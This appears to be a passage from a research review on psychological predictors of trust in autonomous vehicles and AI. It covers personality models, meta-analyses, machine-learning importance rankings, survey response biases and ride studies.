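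Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies of AI more generally and found that usefulness affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. Both results are consistent with trust being a mediator. But Pham and colleagues pooled cross-sectional surveys, which measure everything at one time, and averaging their correlations doesn't show which variable came first any more than a single survey does.

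Results also vary widely around these averages. In Pham and colleagues' data, at least 97% of the variation between studies in each correlation reflected real differences rather than chance. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) found that all six paths it analyzed were positive on average, with the path from usefulness to intention averaging 0.33. But for four of the six, the range within which a new study's result would probably fall included zero. None of these paths involved trust, though there is little reason to expect paths that do to be more stable.

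None of these meta-analyses tests a model that starts with affinity. Researchers can still use them to choose mediators between affinity and trust, and they suggest that a path estimate from one survey poorly predicts the estimate in another.

### The personality route

Personality researchers start from a different place. They arrange traits from the broad to the specific and expect the broad ones to work through the specific ones. Johannes Kraus, David Scholz and Martin Baumann applied this idea to automated driving in 2021, using a general scheme by the marketing researcher John Mowen. Their model has three levels below trust:

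- Broad traits: extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions) and self-esteem.
- Traits for a type of situation: affinity for technology and the tendency to trust other people.
- Tendencies close to the outcome: propensity to trust automation, and how acceptable people find automated driving before they know the particular system.

Affinity for technology therefore comes between personality and trust. A relaxed person is more likely to enjoy working out how machines behave, someone who enjoys machines is more likely to expect automation to be reliable, and that expectation makes them more inclined to trust an automated car. According to the review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, Kraus and colleagues found that people higher in neuroticism had lower affinity, and that people with higher affinity had more trust in automated driving. They also found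 that more extraverted and agreeable people trusted other people more, which in turn was linked to trust in automated driving.

Kraus and colleagues developed the model in one sample and repeated it in another. This is a strength, because a model adjusted to suit one set of answers may fit it partly by luck. The model fitted well in both samples and explained a large share of the variance in trust.

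However, that share doesn't measure how much personality matters, because one of the predictors at the last level is how acceptable people find automated driving, which is an opinion about the technology itself. Someone who already approves of automated driving will probably report more trust in an automated car, so this predictor could account for much of the explained variance even if affinity contributed nothing. Judging affinity requires its total effect across all its paths to trust.

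Effects also shrink along a chain. Suppose the path from neuroticism to affinity is −0.30, the path from affinity to propensity is 0.50, and the path from propensity to trust is 0.50. The effect on trust is then 0.50 for propensity, 0.25 for affinity, and −0.075 for neuroticism. A small study could easily miss the effect of neuroticism. Nordhoff and Lehtonen note that Kraus and colleagues predicted a negative effect of neuroticism on trust but did not confirm it. That result needn't conflict with an indirect effect through affinity.

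### Broad personality traits in an acceptance model

Nordhoff and Lehtonen combined the two approaches by adding the Big Five personality traits to the 2012 acceptance model. In February 2021, 9,339 drivers in nine countries answered questions about conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Nordhoff and Lehtonen tested whether each trait predicted trust, performance expectancy, social influence and the other predictors of intention.

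The traits had little effect. Together they explained 7% of the variance in trust and between 7% and 10% of the variance in the other predictors. In the combined sample, every path from a trait was smaller than 0.25 in absolute value. The largest paths to trust were −0.20 for neuroticism and −0.17 for conscientiousness. By contrast, trust and the other predictors together explained 72% of the variance in intention.

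These results are weaker evidence against the personality route than they may seem. Nordhoff and Lehtonen didn't measure affinity, and Franke and colleagues found that affinity is at most weakly related to the Big Five. In the hierarchical model, broad traits are the furthest from trust, so they should have the smallest effects. A trait such as affinity could affect trust a good deal even if extraversion hardly does.

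Measuring each trait with a single statement probably weakened the paths as well, because a single statement contains more random error than a longer scale, as with feasibility belief. The survey had two statements for each trait, but Nordhoff and Lehtonen dropped one of each pair because it fitted badly. Openness, for example, was measured only by whether people thought they had an active imagination.

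The wording may have distorted the results further. People raised their score on every trait by agreeing with a statement, but lowered their trust score by agreeing that they would be "suspicious" of the cars or "hesitant" about using them. Someone who tends to agree with everything would therefore look nervous, hardworking, outgoing and distrustful. This could help explain why, contrary to Nordhoff and Lehtonen's predictions, conscientious people trusted the cars less and people who got nervous easily expected slightly more benefit from them (0.07).

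A habit of agreeing could also explain a conflict with Kraus and colleagues. In their hierarchical model, the tendency to trust other people predicted trust in automated driving. The agreeableness statement in this study was about being "generally trusting", which is nearly the same, but its path to trust was 0.00. A habit of agreeing would pull this path down and might hide a real link.

In China the five traits explained 37% of the variance in trust, while in the other eight countries they explained between 2% and 11%. Nordhoff and Lehtonen report a path from neuroticism to trust of −0.57 in China and −0.24 in Brazil, which contradicts their statement that neuroticism reduced trust most in Brazil. Their advice to reassure nervous Brazilian drivers in particular therefore singles out the wrong country.

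Their results also show how routes can cancel out. The path from neuroticism to trust was −0.20 and the path from trust to intention to use the car was 0.39, so the indirect effect through trust was about −0.08. The other five routes from neuroticism to intention add up to about +0.11, which brings the total close to zero. The simple correlation between neuroticism and intention is also close to zero (0.02). A survey that measured only intention would have found almost no difference between nervous people and others, even though nervous people trusted the car less.

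Even the direction of the effect on trust can be uncertain for traits as broad as openness. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a driving-simulator study in which more open people trusted automated driving less and took back control earlier and for longer. Kraus and colleagues found no relationship between openness and trust, and Nordhoff and Lehtonen found a slightly positive one (0.08). Someone designing a new study would do better to use the available questions to measure affinity and propensity.

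### Why a good fit doesn't establish the order

Researchers often present good fit as support for their model, and it is support of a limited kind. In the taxi example, the three correlations were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.54. Suppose that a second researcher takes the same data and reverses the arrow between usefulness and trust, so that affinity leads to trust and trust leads to usefulness. The software now gives these paths:

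- affinity to trust: 0.30
- trust to usefulness: 0.46
- affinity directly to usefulness: 0.26

The paths again reproduce all three correlations exactly. For instance, 0.30 × 0.46 + 0.26 gives the correlation of 0.40 between affinity and usefulness. Usefulness mediates two thirds of affinity's effect on trust in the first model and none of it in the second. Fit indices can't distinguish the two models, however large the sample.

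Each degree of freedom in a model is one way the data could contradict it. The taxi model has none, so it cannot fit badly. Pham and colleagues' model had one, and its fit was nearly perfect by every index they report, but a model with so few degrees of freedom will often fit well.

Leaving out paths makes a model easier to contradict with data, but many models can share the same restriction. If affinity affects trust only through usefulness, the correlation between affinity and trust must equal the product of the other two correlations. The same equation holds if trust leads to usefulness, which leads to affinity, or if usefulness leads to both of the others. All three models fit any set of data equally well. The model that starts with trust seems unlikely because affinity is a fairly stable trait and trust in a new taxi is not, but this is a judgment about people rather than a statistical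 result.

Nordhoff and Lehtonen report good fit for their measurement model, with a value of 0.98 on an index for which researchers want at least 0.95. This means the questions grouped together roughly as intended, but it isn't evidence about whether trust leads to intention or intention leads to trust.

The predictors and trust may even have no causal order. In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker considered whether trust in shared automated vehicles, their perceived utility and people's comfort with sharing them all reflect one general acceptance factor. If so, usefulness and trust would correlate because both express the same favorable opinion, and raising one wouldn't necessarily raise the other. *How physicians embrace AI*, a study of doctors, provides some evidence against an extreme version of this idea. Once other beliefs were in the model, a favorable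 attitude to using AI had a strong path to intention (0.54) but almost none to trust (0.04). The expectations of colleagues and others had a clearer link with trust (0.24).

Poor fit can rule out a model, and theory can make some causal orders of the variables more plausible than others. To establish the causal order, researchers need measurements at different times or an experiment that changes one variable.

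### What happens to affinity once beliefs are known

The models make different predictions about what should happen to the coefficient for affinity when a researcher adds other measures to the analysis.

| Model | Main route from affinity to trust | After adding usefulness and ease of use | After adding propensity to trust automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance model with trust after usefulness | Through usefulness and ease of use | Close to zero | Still positive |
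| Acceptance model with trust before usefulness | Through ease of use | Falls, partly for the wrong reason | Still positive |
| Hierarchical personality model | Through propensity | Probably still positive | Close to zero |

The "wrong reason" in the second row is that the researcher has adjusted for something that trust produces. Suppose that trust comes before usefulness, as in the reversed taxi model, and that affinity has an effect of 0.30 on trust. If she adds usefulness as a predictor, the coefficient for affinity falls to 0.10, and she would wrongly conclude that most of its effect runs through usefulness. Before adding any belief to the analysis, she should ask whether it could be a result of trust.

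Real data may not separate the models as clearly as the table does. At the Swiss bank, employees with a higher propensity to trust also thought that ChatGPT performed better. If propensity affects beliefs about driverless cars in the same way, adding usefulness would reduce the coefficient for affinity under the personality model too. Random error in the questions also keeps the coefficient from falling to zero when it should. If the coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.05 when the researcher adds propensity, but only to 0.20 when she adds usefulness instead, the results would favor the personality model. If it falls to 0.10 in both cases, she can't say much about which model is right.

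The order of the predictors also affects how they compare. Suppose affinity leads people to think driverless taxis are feasible, with a path of 0.40, and this belief has a path of 0.50 to trust. If affinity also has a direct path of 0.10, an analysis with both predictors gives 0.50 for feasibility and 0.10 for affinity, so feasibility seems five times as important. But the total effect of affinity is 0.30, because its indirect effect through the belief (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20) adds to the direct path. A company should use the 0.50 when deciding which belief to address, and the 0.30 when guessing from customers' hobbies who will trust its taxis.

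## Comparing how strongly each predictor is related to trust

Kaufman and colleagues asked the same 1,457 young Americans about affinity, early adoption and feasibility belief, and also about their personality, driving style, politics, experience with automated cars, and views on the cars' risks and benefits. They concluded that views on risks and benefits were the best predictors of trust in autonomous vehicles. Feasibility belief was a weaker predictor, and early adoption was weaker still.

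That order is probably right for this group, but the size of the gaps depends on whether one considers each predictor alone or what it adds to the others.

### The survey and the prediction model

Most of the participants were undergraduates who took the survey for course credit. Each participant's trust score combined ten ratings of autonomous vehicles. Kaufman and colleagues labelled scores in the upper half of the scale "high trust" and scores in the lower half "low trust", which put 44.5% of participants in the high-trust group.

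They then trained models to predict which of the two groups a person belonged to from that person's other answers. Each input, called a feature, was something like the answer to one question or the score on a personality scale. They dropped features that overlapped too much with the others or contributed too little, which left 130.

The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to make a prediction, such as whether a person rated feasibility above 3 and then whether they worry about losing control. The software builds each tree from a slightly different sample of the data, so the quirks of any one tree have less effect on the combined prediction.

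Kaufman and colleagues tested the model on people it hadn't been trained on. They divided the sample into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The forest reached a balanced accuracy of 85.8%, which is the average of the percentages of high-trust and low-trust people it classified correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

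Logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers, reached 84.0%. The scores varied by about two points across the five tests, so the forest gained little from its ability to detect complicated combinations of answers. Both figures may be slightly too high because Kaufman and colleagues seem to have chosen the features using everyone's trust scores, including those the models later had to predict in testing.

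### Differences between people with high and low trust

The simplest way to compare the predictors is one question at a time, without a prediction model. The table gives Cohen's d for the questions closest to the three predictors, with the overall risk-benefit judgement for comparison. The last column gives each question's importance rank in the random forest.

| Question | d | Approximate r | Chance that a random high-trust person scores higher | Importance rank |
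|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall balance of risks and benefits | 1.66 | 0.64 | 88% | 1 |
| Autonomous vehicles are feasible | 0.88 | 0.40 | 73% | 7 |
| Quick to adopt technology | 0.65 | 0.31 | 68% | 17 |
| Enjoys learning technology | 0.55 | 0.26 | 65% | Below 20 |
| Sees oneself as technology-oriented | 0.46 | 0.22 | 63% | Below 20 |
| Enjoys analyzing technology | 0.33 | 0.16 | 59% | Below 20 |

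Kaufman and colleagues report d and the ranks, and the other two columns follow from d. The formula for the correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq))

where p and q are the shares of people in the two groups. Here p is 0.445 and q is 0.555, so 1/(pq) is about 4.05. For being quick to adopt technology, r is 0.65 / √(0.42 + 4.05), or 0.31. To get the percentage, one divides d by √2 and finds the share of a bell curve that lies below the result. For the same question, 0.65 / √2 is 0.46, and 68% of a bell curve lies below that point. Many pairs of people will tie on a five-point scale, and the calculation in effect counts each tie as half a win.

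The gap between feasibility and quick adoption is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.77 to 0.99 for feasibility and from about 0.54 to 0.76 for quick adoption. Each predictor was also measured with a single question, so neither had the advantage of a longer, more reliable scale.

The last four rows of the table appear to be the study's four affinity questions. Because Kaufman and colleagues analyzed them separately, readers can partly separate early adoption from affinity. Of the four, the question about adopting technology quickly has the strongest link with trust. The question about enjoying analyzing technology has the weakest, at about half the size. Rosa, who repairs scanners but has kept her phone for eight years, would score low on the first and high on the second. If these labels describe the questions well, trust is more closely related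 to eagerness for new technology than to curiosity about how it works.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of AI advice, also gives little reason to expect curious people to be more trusting. It measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of demanding thinking on which the ATI scale builds. People with a higher need for cognition expected the AI to be slightly less accurate before they had seen it work. Each additional point on the need for cognition scale was associated with a drop of about 2 points in expected accuracy, which was measured from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval just includes zero, so there may be no relationship, but a clearly positive one is unlikely.

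Combining the four affinity questions into one score would probably not have helped much. If they correlate with one another at about 0.50, their average would correlate with trust at about 0.30, no better than the quick-adoption question alone. Skill seems to matter even less. The groups differed by only 0.18 to 0.23 on five questions about being good or experienced with technology.

### What an importance score measures

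Kaufman and colleagues ranked the features using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among them. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the winnings across every order in which the players could join the team.

Suppose a model estimates a student's chance of being in the high-trust group from two answers, one about feasibility and one about the overall balance of risks and benefits. Without either answer, the estimate is 45%. It rises to 60% with her feasibility answer alone, 75% with her risk-benefit answer alone, and 80% with both.

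- If feasibility comes first, it adds 15 points. If it comes second, it adds 5. Its SHAP value is the average, 10.
- If the risk-benefit answer comes first, it adds 30 points. If it comes second, it adds 20. Its SHAP value is 25.

The two values add up to 35, the difference between 45% and 80%. With 130 features, the software can't go through every possible order, so it uses shortcuts. A feature's importance is the average size of its SHAP values across everyone in the study, regardless of whether each value raises or lowers the prediction.

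Feasibility ranked seventh out of 130 features in the full model. The six features above it all concern risks or benefits: the overall balance of the two, reducing accidents, ease of use, fun, losing control, and not understanding the car's decisions. Trust in technology companies ranked eighth. Being quick to adopt ranked 17th, and none of the other affinity questions reached the top 20.

A ranking doesn't show how much the features differ in importance. The seventh feature could be almost as important as the sixth or only half as important, and the SHAP values are needed to tell which. Those values also describe only one model. Kaufman and colleagues first used linear discriminant analysis to condense their features into ten weighted combinations. The standard version produces only one combination when there are two groups, and they don't explain how they got ten, which makes the ranking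 harder to reproduce.

### Why a related predictor can have a low rank

In the example, feasibility moved the prediction by 15 points on its own but was credited with only 10, because the risk-benefit answer contained some of the same information. A predictor can lose much more of its credit when the model includes a hundred other features.

The overlap may arise because the predictor affects trust through the other beliefs, as in a mediation model. Someone who adopts technology quickly may expect a driverless car to be fun and easy to use, and trust it more for those reasons. Her attitude to new gadgets would then add little to a prediction that already includes her answers about fun and ease of use. Early adoption would rank low even though it was the source of her trust. Feasibility belief could rank lower for the same reason, since a person who doubts that the cars can work is unlikely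 to think they will prevent crashes.

But a low rank is not evidence that this is happening, because a general liking for driverless cars or a tendency to trust machines could produce the same overlap. Kaufman and colleagues asked about trust in companies and government but didn't measure the tendency to trust machines. This omission may matter, because in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, each extra point of propensity to trust automation, on a five-point scale, was associated with an expected accuracy 8.4 points higher. The figure was 7.3 after controlling for AI literacy and need for cognition.

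### Removing groups of questions

Kaufman and colleagues ran two ablation studies, in which they removed some of the features, retrained the model, and measured how much accuracy it lost. With only the questions about risks and benefits, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points to 84.6%. Without those questions, it fell by 12 points to 73.8%.

A loss of 1.2 points is about 17 people out of 1,457, which is less than the usual variation between the five tests. If a taxi company only wants to predict who trusts the cars, and it already knows what its customers think of the risks and benefits, it would therefore gain little by also asking whether they are early adopters or think the cars are feasible.

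Without the risk-benefit questions, the other questions predict trust with 73.8% accuracy, which is 23.8 points better than guessing. The full model is 35.8 points better than guessing, so the other questions alone achieve two thirds of its improvement. The two sets of questions mostly carry the same information about trust. Of the 35.8 points, roughly 23 could come from either set, 12 depend on the risk-benefit questions, and about 1 depends on the others.

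After the risk-benefit questions were removed, Kaufman and colleagues list feasibility as the third-strongest predictor, behind trust in technology companies and trust in carmakers. Feasibility had ranked seventh, but the six features above it were all removed, so it would have risen to first if nothing else had changed. Instead, trust in the two kinds of company overtook it, so removing the questions strengthened those two predictors relative to feasibility. The rise from seventh to third therefore does not by itself show that feasibility had been related to trust through views on risks and benefits.

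The group differences give a rough estimate of how well each question alone would classify people. If answers in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify about 67% of people correctly using feasibility and 63% using quick adoption. The single question about the overall balance of risks and benefits would reach about 80%, so the other 129 features add only about 6 percentage points.

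Researchers with these data could answer the question more directly by removing feasibility belief itself from the model that has no risk-benefit questions and measuring how far accuracy falls below 73.8%. They could then do the same with all four affinity questions at once, because if only one is removed, the other three can make up for much of the loss.

### How the study's design affects the ranking

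Only one of the ten ratings in the trust score asks directly whether people would trust an autonomous vehicle. Several of the others closely resemble the questions that predict the score:

| Question used as a predictor | Similar question in the trust score |
|---|---|
| The cars can reduce crashes | The cars are more dependable than human drivers |
| Concern that the cars can't handle varied weather and terrain | The cars will adapt well to new environments |
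| Overall balance of risks and benefits | Using one would be dangerous to me; using one would be a good idea |

Someone who thinks the cars are dangerous will give low ratings for both the balance of risks and benefits and "trust" in the cars' safety. This overlap strengthens the measured link with trust most for the risk-benefit questions. Only one trust question, about new environments, is close to feasibility, and none is close to quick adoption. The predictors rank in the same order as their overlap with the trust score, so the true gaps between them are probably smaller than the published ones.

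Splitting trust into high and low puts people who score 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale in different groups, but groups people who score 3.1 with those who score 5. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the correlations with the full score would be about a quarter larger than those in the first table, at roughly 0.50 for feasibility and 0.39 for quick adoption. This correction raises every correlation by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order. Using the full score could change the importance ranks, however. With the split, a question's ability to distinguish mild supporters from real enthusiasts doesn't count towards its rank, because both are in the high-trust group. Early adoption may well be a question that distinguishes them.

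Kaufman and colleagues screened the features for overlap, but many remained closely related because the limit was a variance inflation factor of 10, which allows the other features to account for up to 90% of a feature's variance. When several questions measure nearly the same thing, their importance is split among them and each ranks lower. This probably lowered the ranks of the four affinity questions, which could have been combined into a single scale. It doesn't explain why the risk-benefit questions rank so high, since their importance is split too. They make up about 15% of the features but 12 of the top 20.

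The sample was 73.9% female. Women were more common in the low-trust group (79%) than in the high-trust group (69%), but gender was not important in the full model. A more serious concern is that predictors may differ in strength between men and women, in which case the ranking mainly applies to young women. Age and education had almost no relation to trust (d = 0.11 and 0.01). This is expected when more than three quarters of the sample are between 18 and 21, so it is weak evidence about the wider population.

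### An earlier study with one trust question

Some of these problems don't apply to an older study that used similar methods. For *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020), Ayoub, Yang and Zhou surveyed Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After removing careless answers, they had 1,054 adults of widely varying ages, 47.5% of them women. More than three quarters had never been in an autonomous vehicle.

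The study measured trust with one question, "In general, how much would you trust an autonomous vehicle", so the outcome did not include separate ratings of danger or usefulness. XGBoost, a model that combines decision trees, sorted people into trust and distrust groups with 85.5% accuracy. Logistic regression was again close behind, at 83.1%. Because 59% of the sample was in the trust group, always predicting trust would have been 59% accurate.

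Perceived benefit and perceived risk were the two most important features here as well, so the mixture of questions in the later study's trust score can't be the only reason they lead the other predictors. Eagerness to adopt new technologies ranked fifth of the model's 21 features. Ayoub and colleagues did not ask about feasibility.

They report each main predictor's correlation with trust and the total of its SHAP values. The SHAP values here are in log odds, so dividing a total by 1,054 and exponentiating the result gives the typical factor by which an answer raised or lowered the odds of trust.

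| Predictor | Correlation with trust | Typical change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 0.61 | 2.5 times |
| Perceived risk | −0.37 | 1.7 times |
| Knowledge of autonomous vehicles | 0.41 | 1.3 times |
| Eagerness to adopt | 0.42 | 1.25 times |
| Excitement when driving | 0.25 | 1.25 times |
| Years of driving | −0.24 | 1.2 times |

For someone with a 50% chance of trusting the cars, multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises that chance to about 71%, and multiplying them by 1.25 raises it to about 56%.

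Eagerness to adopt correlates slightly more strongly with trust than perceived risk does, but its SHAP total is less than half as large. This is probably because eager people also tend to see more benefits and know more about the cars, so those answers already give the model most of the same information. Perceived risk seems to add more information that the other answers don't contain. Which predictor is stronger therefore depends on whether the researcher knows anything else about the person.

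The correlation of 0.42 for eagerness is higher than the 0.31 for quick adoption among students. These are probably the right figures to compare, because Ayoub and colleagues describe their outcome as a two-group variable. If they used the original seven-point answers instead, it is fairer to compare 0.42 with 0.39, and the studies nearly agree. A difference could also arise because one study covered a wider range of ages, or because one asked about eagerness and the other about speed.

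The trust group had 624 people and the distrust group 430. Together they make up the whole sample, with nobody left at the neutral midpoint, so some neutral people may have been put in one of the groups. Ayoub and colleagues say that fear of driving changes the effect of eagerness, but a survey designer can safely ignore this interaction because its SHAP total was only about a fortieth of the total for eagerness itself.

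Ayoub and colleagues conclude that variables related to dispositional trust predict trust better than those related to initial learned trust. They classify perceived risk and benefit as dispositional, and eagerness to adopt new technologies as learned. In Hoff and Bashir's scheme, a general eagerness for technology would be closer to a disposition, while an opinion about the benefits of autonomous vehicles would be learned. Under that classification, the same results indicate that beliefs about the cars predict trust better than general traits do.

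### Meta-analyses of personal predictors

Meta-analyses cover many more systems and people, but their categories are broader. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) pooled 104 articles published up to April 2023. Among personal characteristics, attitude toward technology had the strongest correlation with trust in AI, averaging 0.58, or 0.65 after correction for measurement error.

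This estimate is much higher than the figures for quick adoption and eagerness in the two surveys about cars. It is based on only eight studies, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from 0.37 to 0.93. Results also varied greatly between studies. Yu estimates that the true correlations in 80% of settings lie between 0.18 and 1.11, although no correlation can exceed 1. The impossible upper limit is a sign that the results are too scattered for the average to be very informative.

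The category combines affinity for technology, personal innovativeness and attachment to technology. Scales like the TA-EG, which include statements close to trust, would also fit in it. The 0.65 is therefore evidence that people who favor technology tend to trust AI more, but it can't show whether affinity or early adoption is the stronger predictor. No category covered feasibility belief.

Propensity to trust had a corrected correlation of 0.25 with trust in AI. Yu defines this as a tendency to trust others in general, so a measure of propensity to trust automated technology would probably correlate more strongly. Risk had an average correlation of only 0.03. This seems to contradict both surveys about cars, but the risk category combines people's expectations of harm with features of the task, such as the amount at stake. A person can see that a task is risky and still think the AI is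 the safest way to do it.

Broad personality traits predict trust only weakly in both kinds of evidence. In the meta-analysis, the corrected correlations for the Big Five range from −0.05 for conscientiousness to 0.11 for extraversion and emotional stability. The differences that Kaufman and colleagues found among students convert to correlations of at most about 0.08 in either direction.

Correlations this small help explain why individual studies of personality disagree. Kaufman and colleagues cite one study in which extraverts trusted automation less and another in which they trusted it more. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 200 people will usually find a correlation between −0.04 and 0.24, and has about a 29% chance of a statistically significant result. A reviewer who counts significant findings could easily conclude that extraversion matters only in some settings, when the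 studies were too small to detect the correlation reliably.

An average over all personal characteristics is not very informative. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports that Kaplan and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of 65 articles found small overall effects of human characteristics. The overall effect can be small even if a few characteristics matter a good deal. In Yu's data, age, gender and education have correlations with trust between −0.01 and 0.04, and averaging them with attitude toward technology would hide the one strong result.

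Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Yu reports corrected correlations with trust of 0.26 for transparency and 0.24 for performance. Being quick to adopt technology has a correlation of 0.31 among students, so it is at least as closely related to trust as these features of the AI system are. But many of the transparency studies were experiments in which researchers changed the system, while the figure for quick adoption comes from people who rated both themselves and the cars in one survey.

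That difference in method can have a large effect on the results. In the meta-analysis, people's experience with AI correlated with trust at 0.47 in correlational studies but only 0.09 in experiments. This may be because participants in an experiment often judge a specific system they have just seen, so their background matters less. If attitudes to technology follow the same pattern, the estimate of 0.65 is too high for predicting how people will respond to a system in front of them.

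## Testing the link beyond a single questionnaire

In Kaufman and colleagues' survey, early adoption of technology correlated with trust in autonomous vehicles at about 0.31, but participants reported both in one sitting. Apart from any overlap between the questions, the correlation could come from the way people fill in questionnaires, from trust leading people to adopt early, or from something like income that affects both. Testing each explanation requires a different study design.

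### Habits of answering

Common method variance is correlation that arises because researchers measured two things in the same way, such as in one questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with any statement. Others are in a good mood that day, or remember calling themselves modern earlier in the questionnaire and want to sound consistent.

Suppose that a scale about gadgets and a scale about driverless cars have nothing to do with each other, but that scores on each correlate at 0.4 with a habit of agreeing. Researchers would say that each scale loads 0.4 on a shared response style. The two scales will then correlate with each other at

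0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

In a survey of 500 people, a correlation of 0.16 is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so a researcher might well report that gadget lovers trust driverless cars.

If a shared response style affected Kaufman and colleagues' survey this strongly, it would account for 0.16 of the 0.31 correlation. Without it, the correlation between early adoption and trust would be (0.31 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.18. The real distortion is probably smaller, because some of the trust questions were worded negatively, such as whether using the car would be dangerous, so a habit of agreeing would partly cancel out.

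Lai, Ran and colleagues found a much higher correlation in a survey of 934 people in China (*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, 2026). People who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted generative AI more, with a coefficient of 0.69 after adjustment for age, gender, education and several other characteristics. A response style could not plausibly produce that figure by itself, because it would have to load about 0.83 on both measures. It may still contribute, since all ten trust statements are positive. Three are conditional, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who distrusts chatbots could agree with that, but people who agreed with these three also tended to agree with the other seven.

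Asking about the predictor and the outcome on separate occasions removes the effects of a passing mood and weakens the wish to be consistent. This was one advantage of the three sessions Scholz and colleagues used. It does not remove lasting habits, such as a tendency to agree. If that tendency correlates at 0.5 between two sessions, the false correlation falls only from 0.16 to 0.08. To remove it completely, at least one measure must be something other than a rating, such as a purchase record, a test score or a log of what a driver did.

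### Trust that comes first

Even with purchase records, trust may have led to early adoption rather than the reverse. For example, a woman who trusts big technology companies might have bought smart speakers for every room in 2017, within a month of their launch, and then said in a 2026 survey that she is quick to adopt technology and trusts driverless cars. Her trust in driverless cars in 2026 can't have caused the 2017 purchase, but a long-standing trust in technology could explain both.

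Repeated measurement can help establish whether early adoption or trust comes first. Suppose a researcher asks the same people about both in January and again in July. In January the two correlate at 0.30, and trust in January correlates with trust in July at 0.60. If early adoption has no further influence on trust, it should correlate with July trust at only 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18. If the researcher finds 0.30 instead, early adopters' trust has held up better or risen more than other people's, and early adoption has a coefficient of about 0.13 for July trust once January trust is in the model. She should then run the same test in the other direction, from January trust to July adoption.

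The method has two weaknesses. Random error in the January trust scores prevents the model from fully accounting for people's initial trust, so early adoption appears to predict a change when it doesn't. And if nothing happens between January and July, few people will change their minds, so the best time for such a study is just before a robotaxi service opens in a city.

### Third causes

Age, gender, income or knowledge can make the trait and trust correlate by affecting both, but each may contribute less than expected. In Franke and colleagues' population-matched sample, men's average affinity was one point higher than women's, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46 between gender and affinity. In Kaufman and colleagues' survey, gender and trust correlated at only about 0.11. If gender were the only link, affinity and trust would correlate at about 0.46 × 0.11, or 0.05. This estimate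 is rough because the samples differ, but gender is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Several small third causes can add up, so researchers usually include them all in a regression. This works for age and gender, which affinity can't change. Knowledge is harder to handle because it may be a mediator. Rosa, the hobbyist, may trust driverless cars because of what she has learned from reading about machines for fun. The researcher should therefore report results with and without adjusting for knowledge.

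Regression can adjust only for measured variables. An experiment can also account for unmeasured ones, because random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except what the researcher changes. Researchers can't assign people to be hobbyists or early adopters, but they can change what people are told about feasibility.

Half the participants could read a short, true account of where robotaxis already carry passengers and how the cars get charged and cleaned. The other half would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate how feasible robotaxis are and, in a second session a few days later, how much they trust them. Suppose the account raises feasibility belief by 0.5 standard deviations and trust by 0.1. If it affects trust only through feasibility belief, each standard deviation of feasibility belief adds 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, standard deviations to trust. That would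 be half the effect suggested by the correlation of 0.40 among Kaufman and colleagues' participants.

The account shouldn't mention crashes, since it could then raise trust by making the cars seem safer. Even a plain statement that the cars have carried millions of people may reassure readers about safety, so the researcher should measure perceived risk as well. She would also need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.1 standard deviations.

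### Studies with real cars

People's habits in answering questionnaires matter less when researchers watch what they do. In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people drive a Tesla Model S around a 24-kilometer loop north of Berlin. None had used its Autopilot before. Whenever the car offered it, they could switch on automatic speed control, alone or with automatic steering. Experimenters in the car noted whether they did so in each of six two-minute stretches.

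Drivers who scored higher on the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale handed over control in more of the stretches (r = 0.46). This is some of the most direct evidence that affinity is related to behavior as well as opinions. But with only 38 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.68. Drivers also used one of the two forms of automation in 207 of the 228 stretches, so if both forms counted as handing over control, the correlation depends on the 21 stretches in which they used neither.

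The drivers were also unusually keen on technology, with an average affinity of 5.05, about 1.3 standard deviations above Franke and colleagues' population-matched sample. Halama and colleagues suspect that the chance to drive an automated car attracted people who were likely to use the automation. Correlations are usually weaker in such a uniform group, so 0.46 is surprisingly high, and a larger study may well find a weaker correlation.

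It's also unclear whether trust explains the link. The drivers filled in the affinity scale after the drive, so an enjoyable hour in a Tesla could have raised their scores. One of the scale's statements is about liking to test what new systems can do, which is part of switching on Autopilot for the first time. A curious driver may hand over control to see whether the car can cope, while keeping her hands close to the wheel.

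The drivers' ratings of trust during the drive correlated with handing over at only 0.25. The calculation treated each driver's six ratings as if they came from six different people, so the p-value makes the correlation look more certain than it is. Halama and colleagues don't report how affinity correlated with trust.

A ride study at the University of Salerno did measure both. Mosaferchi, Califano and Naddeo (2023), in *How Personality, Demographics, and Technology Affinity Affect Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 19 engineering students the same affinity scale, took each on a ten-minute ride around campus, and then had them fill in Jian's trust scale. The car followed a pre-recorded route and couldn't detect obstacles, so its programmer rode along in case of danger. Students with higher affinity trusted the car significantly more.

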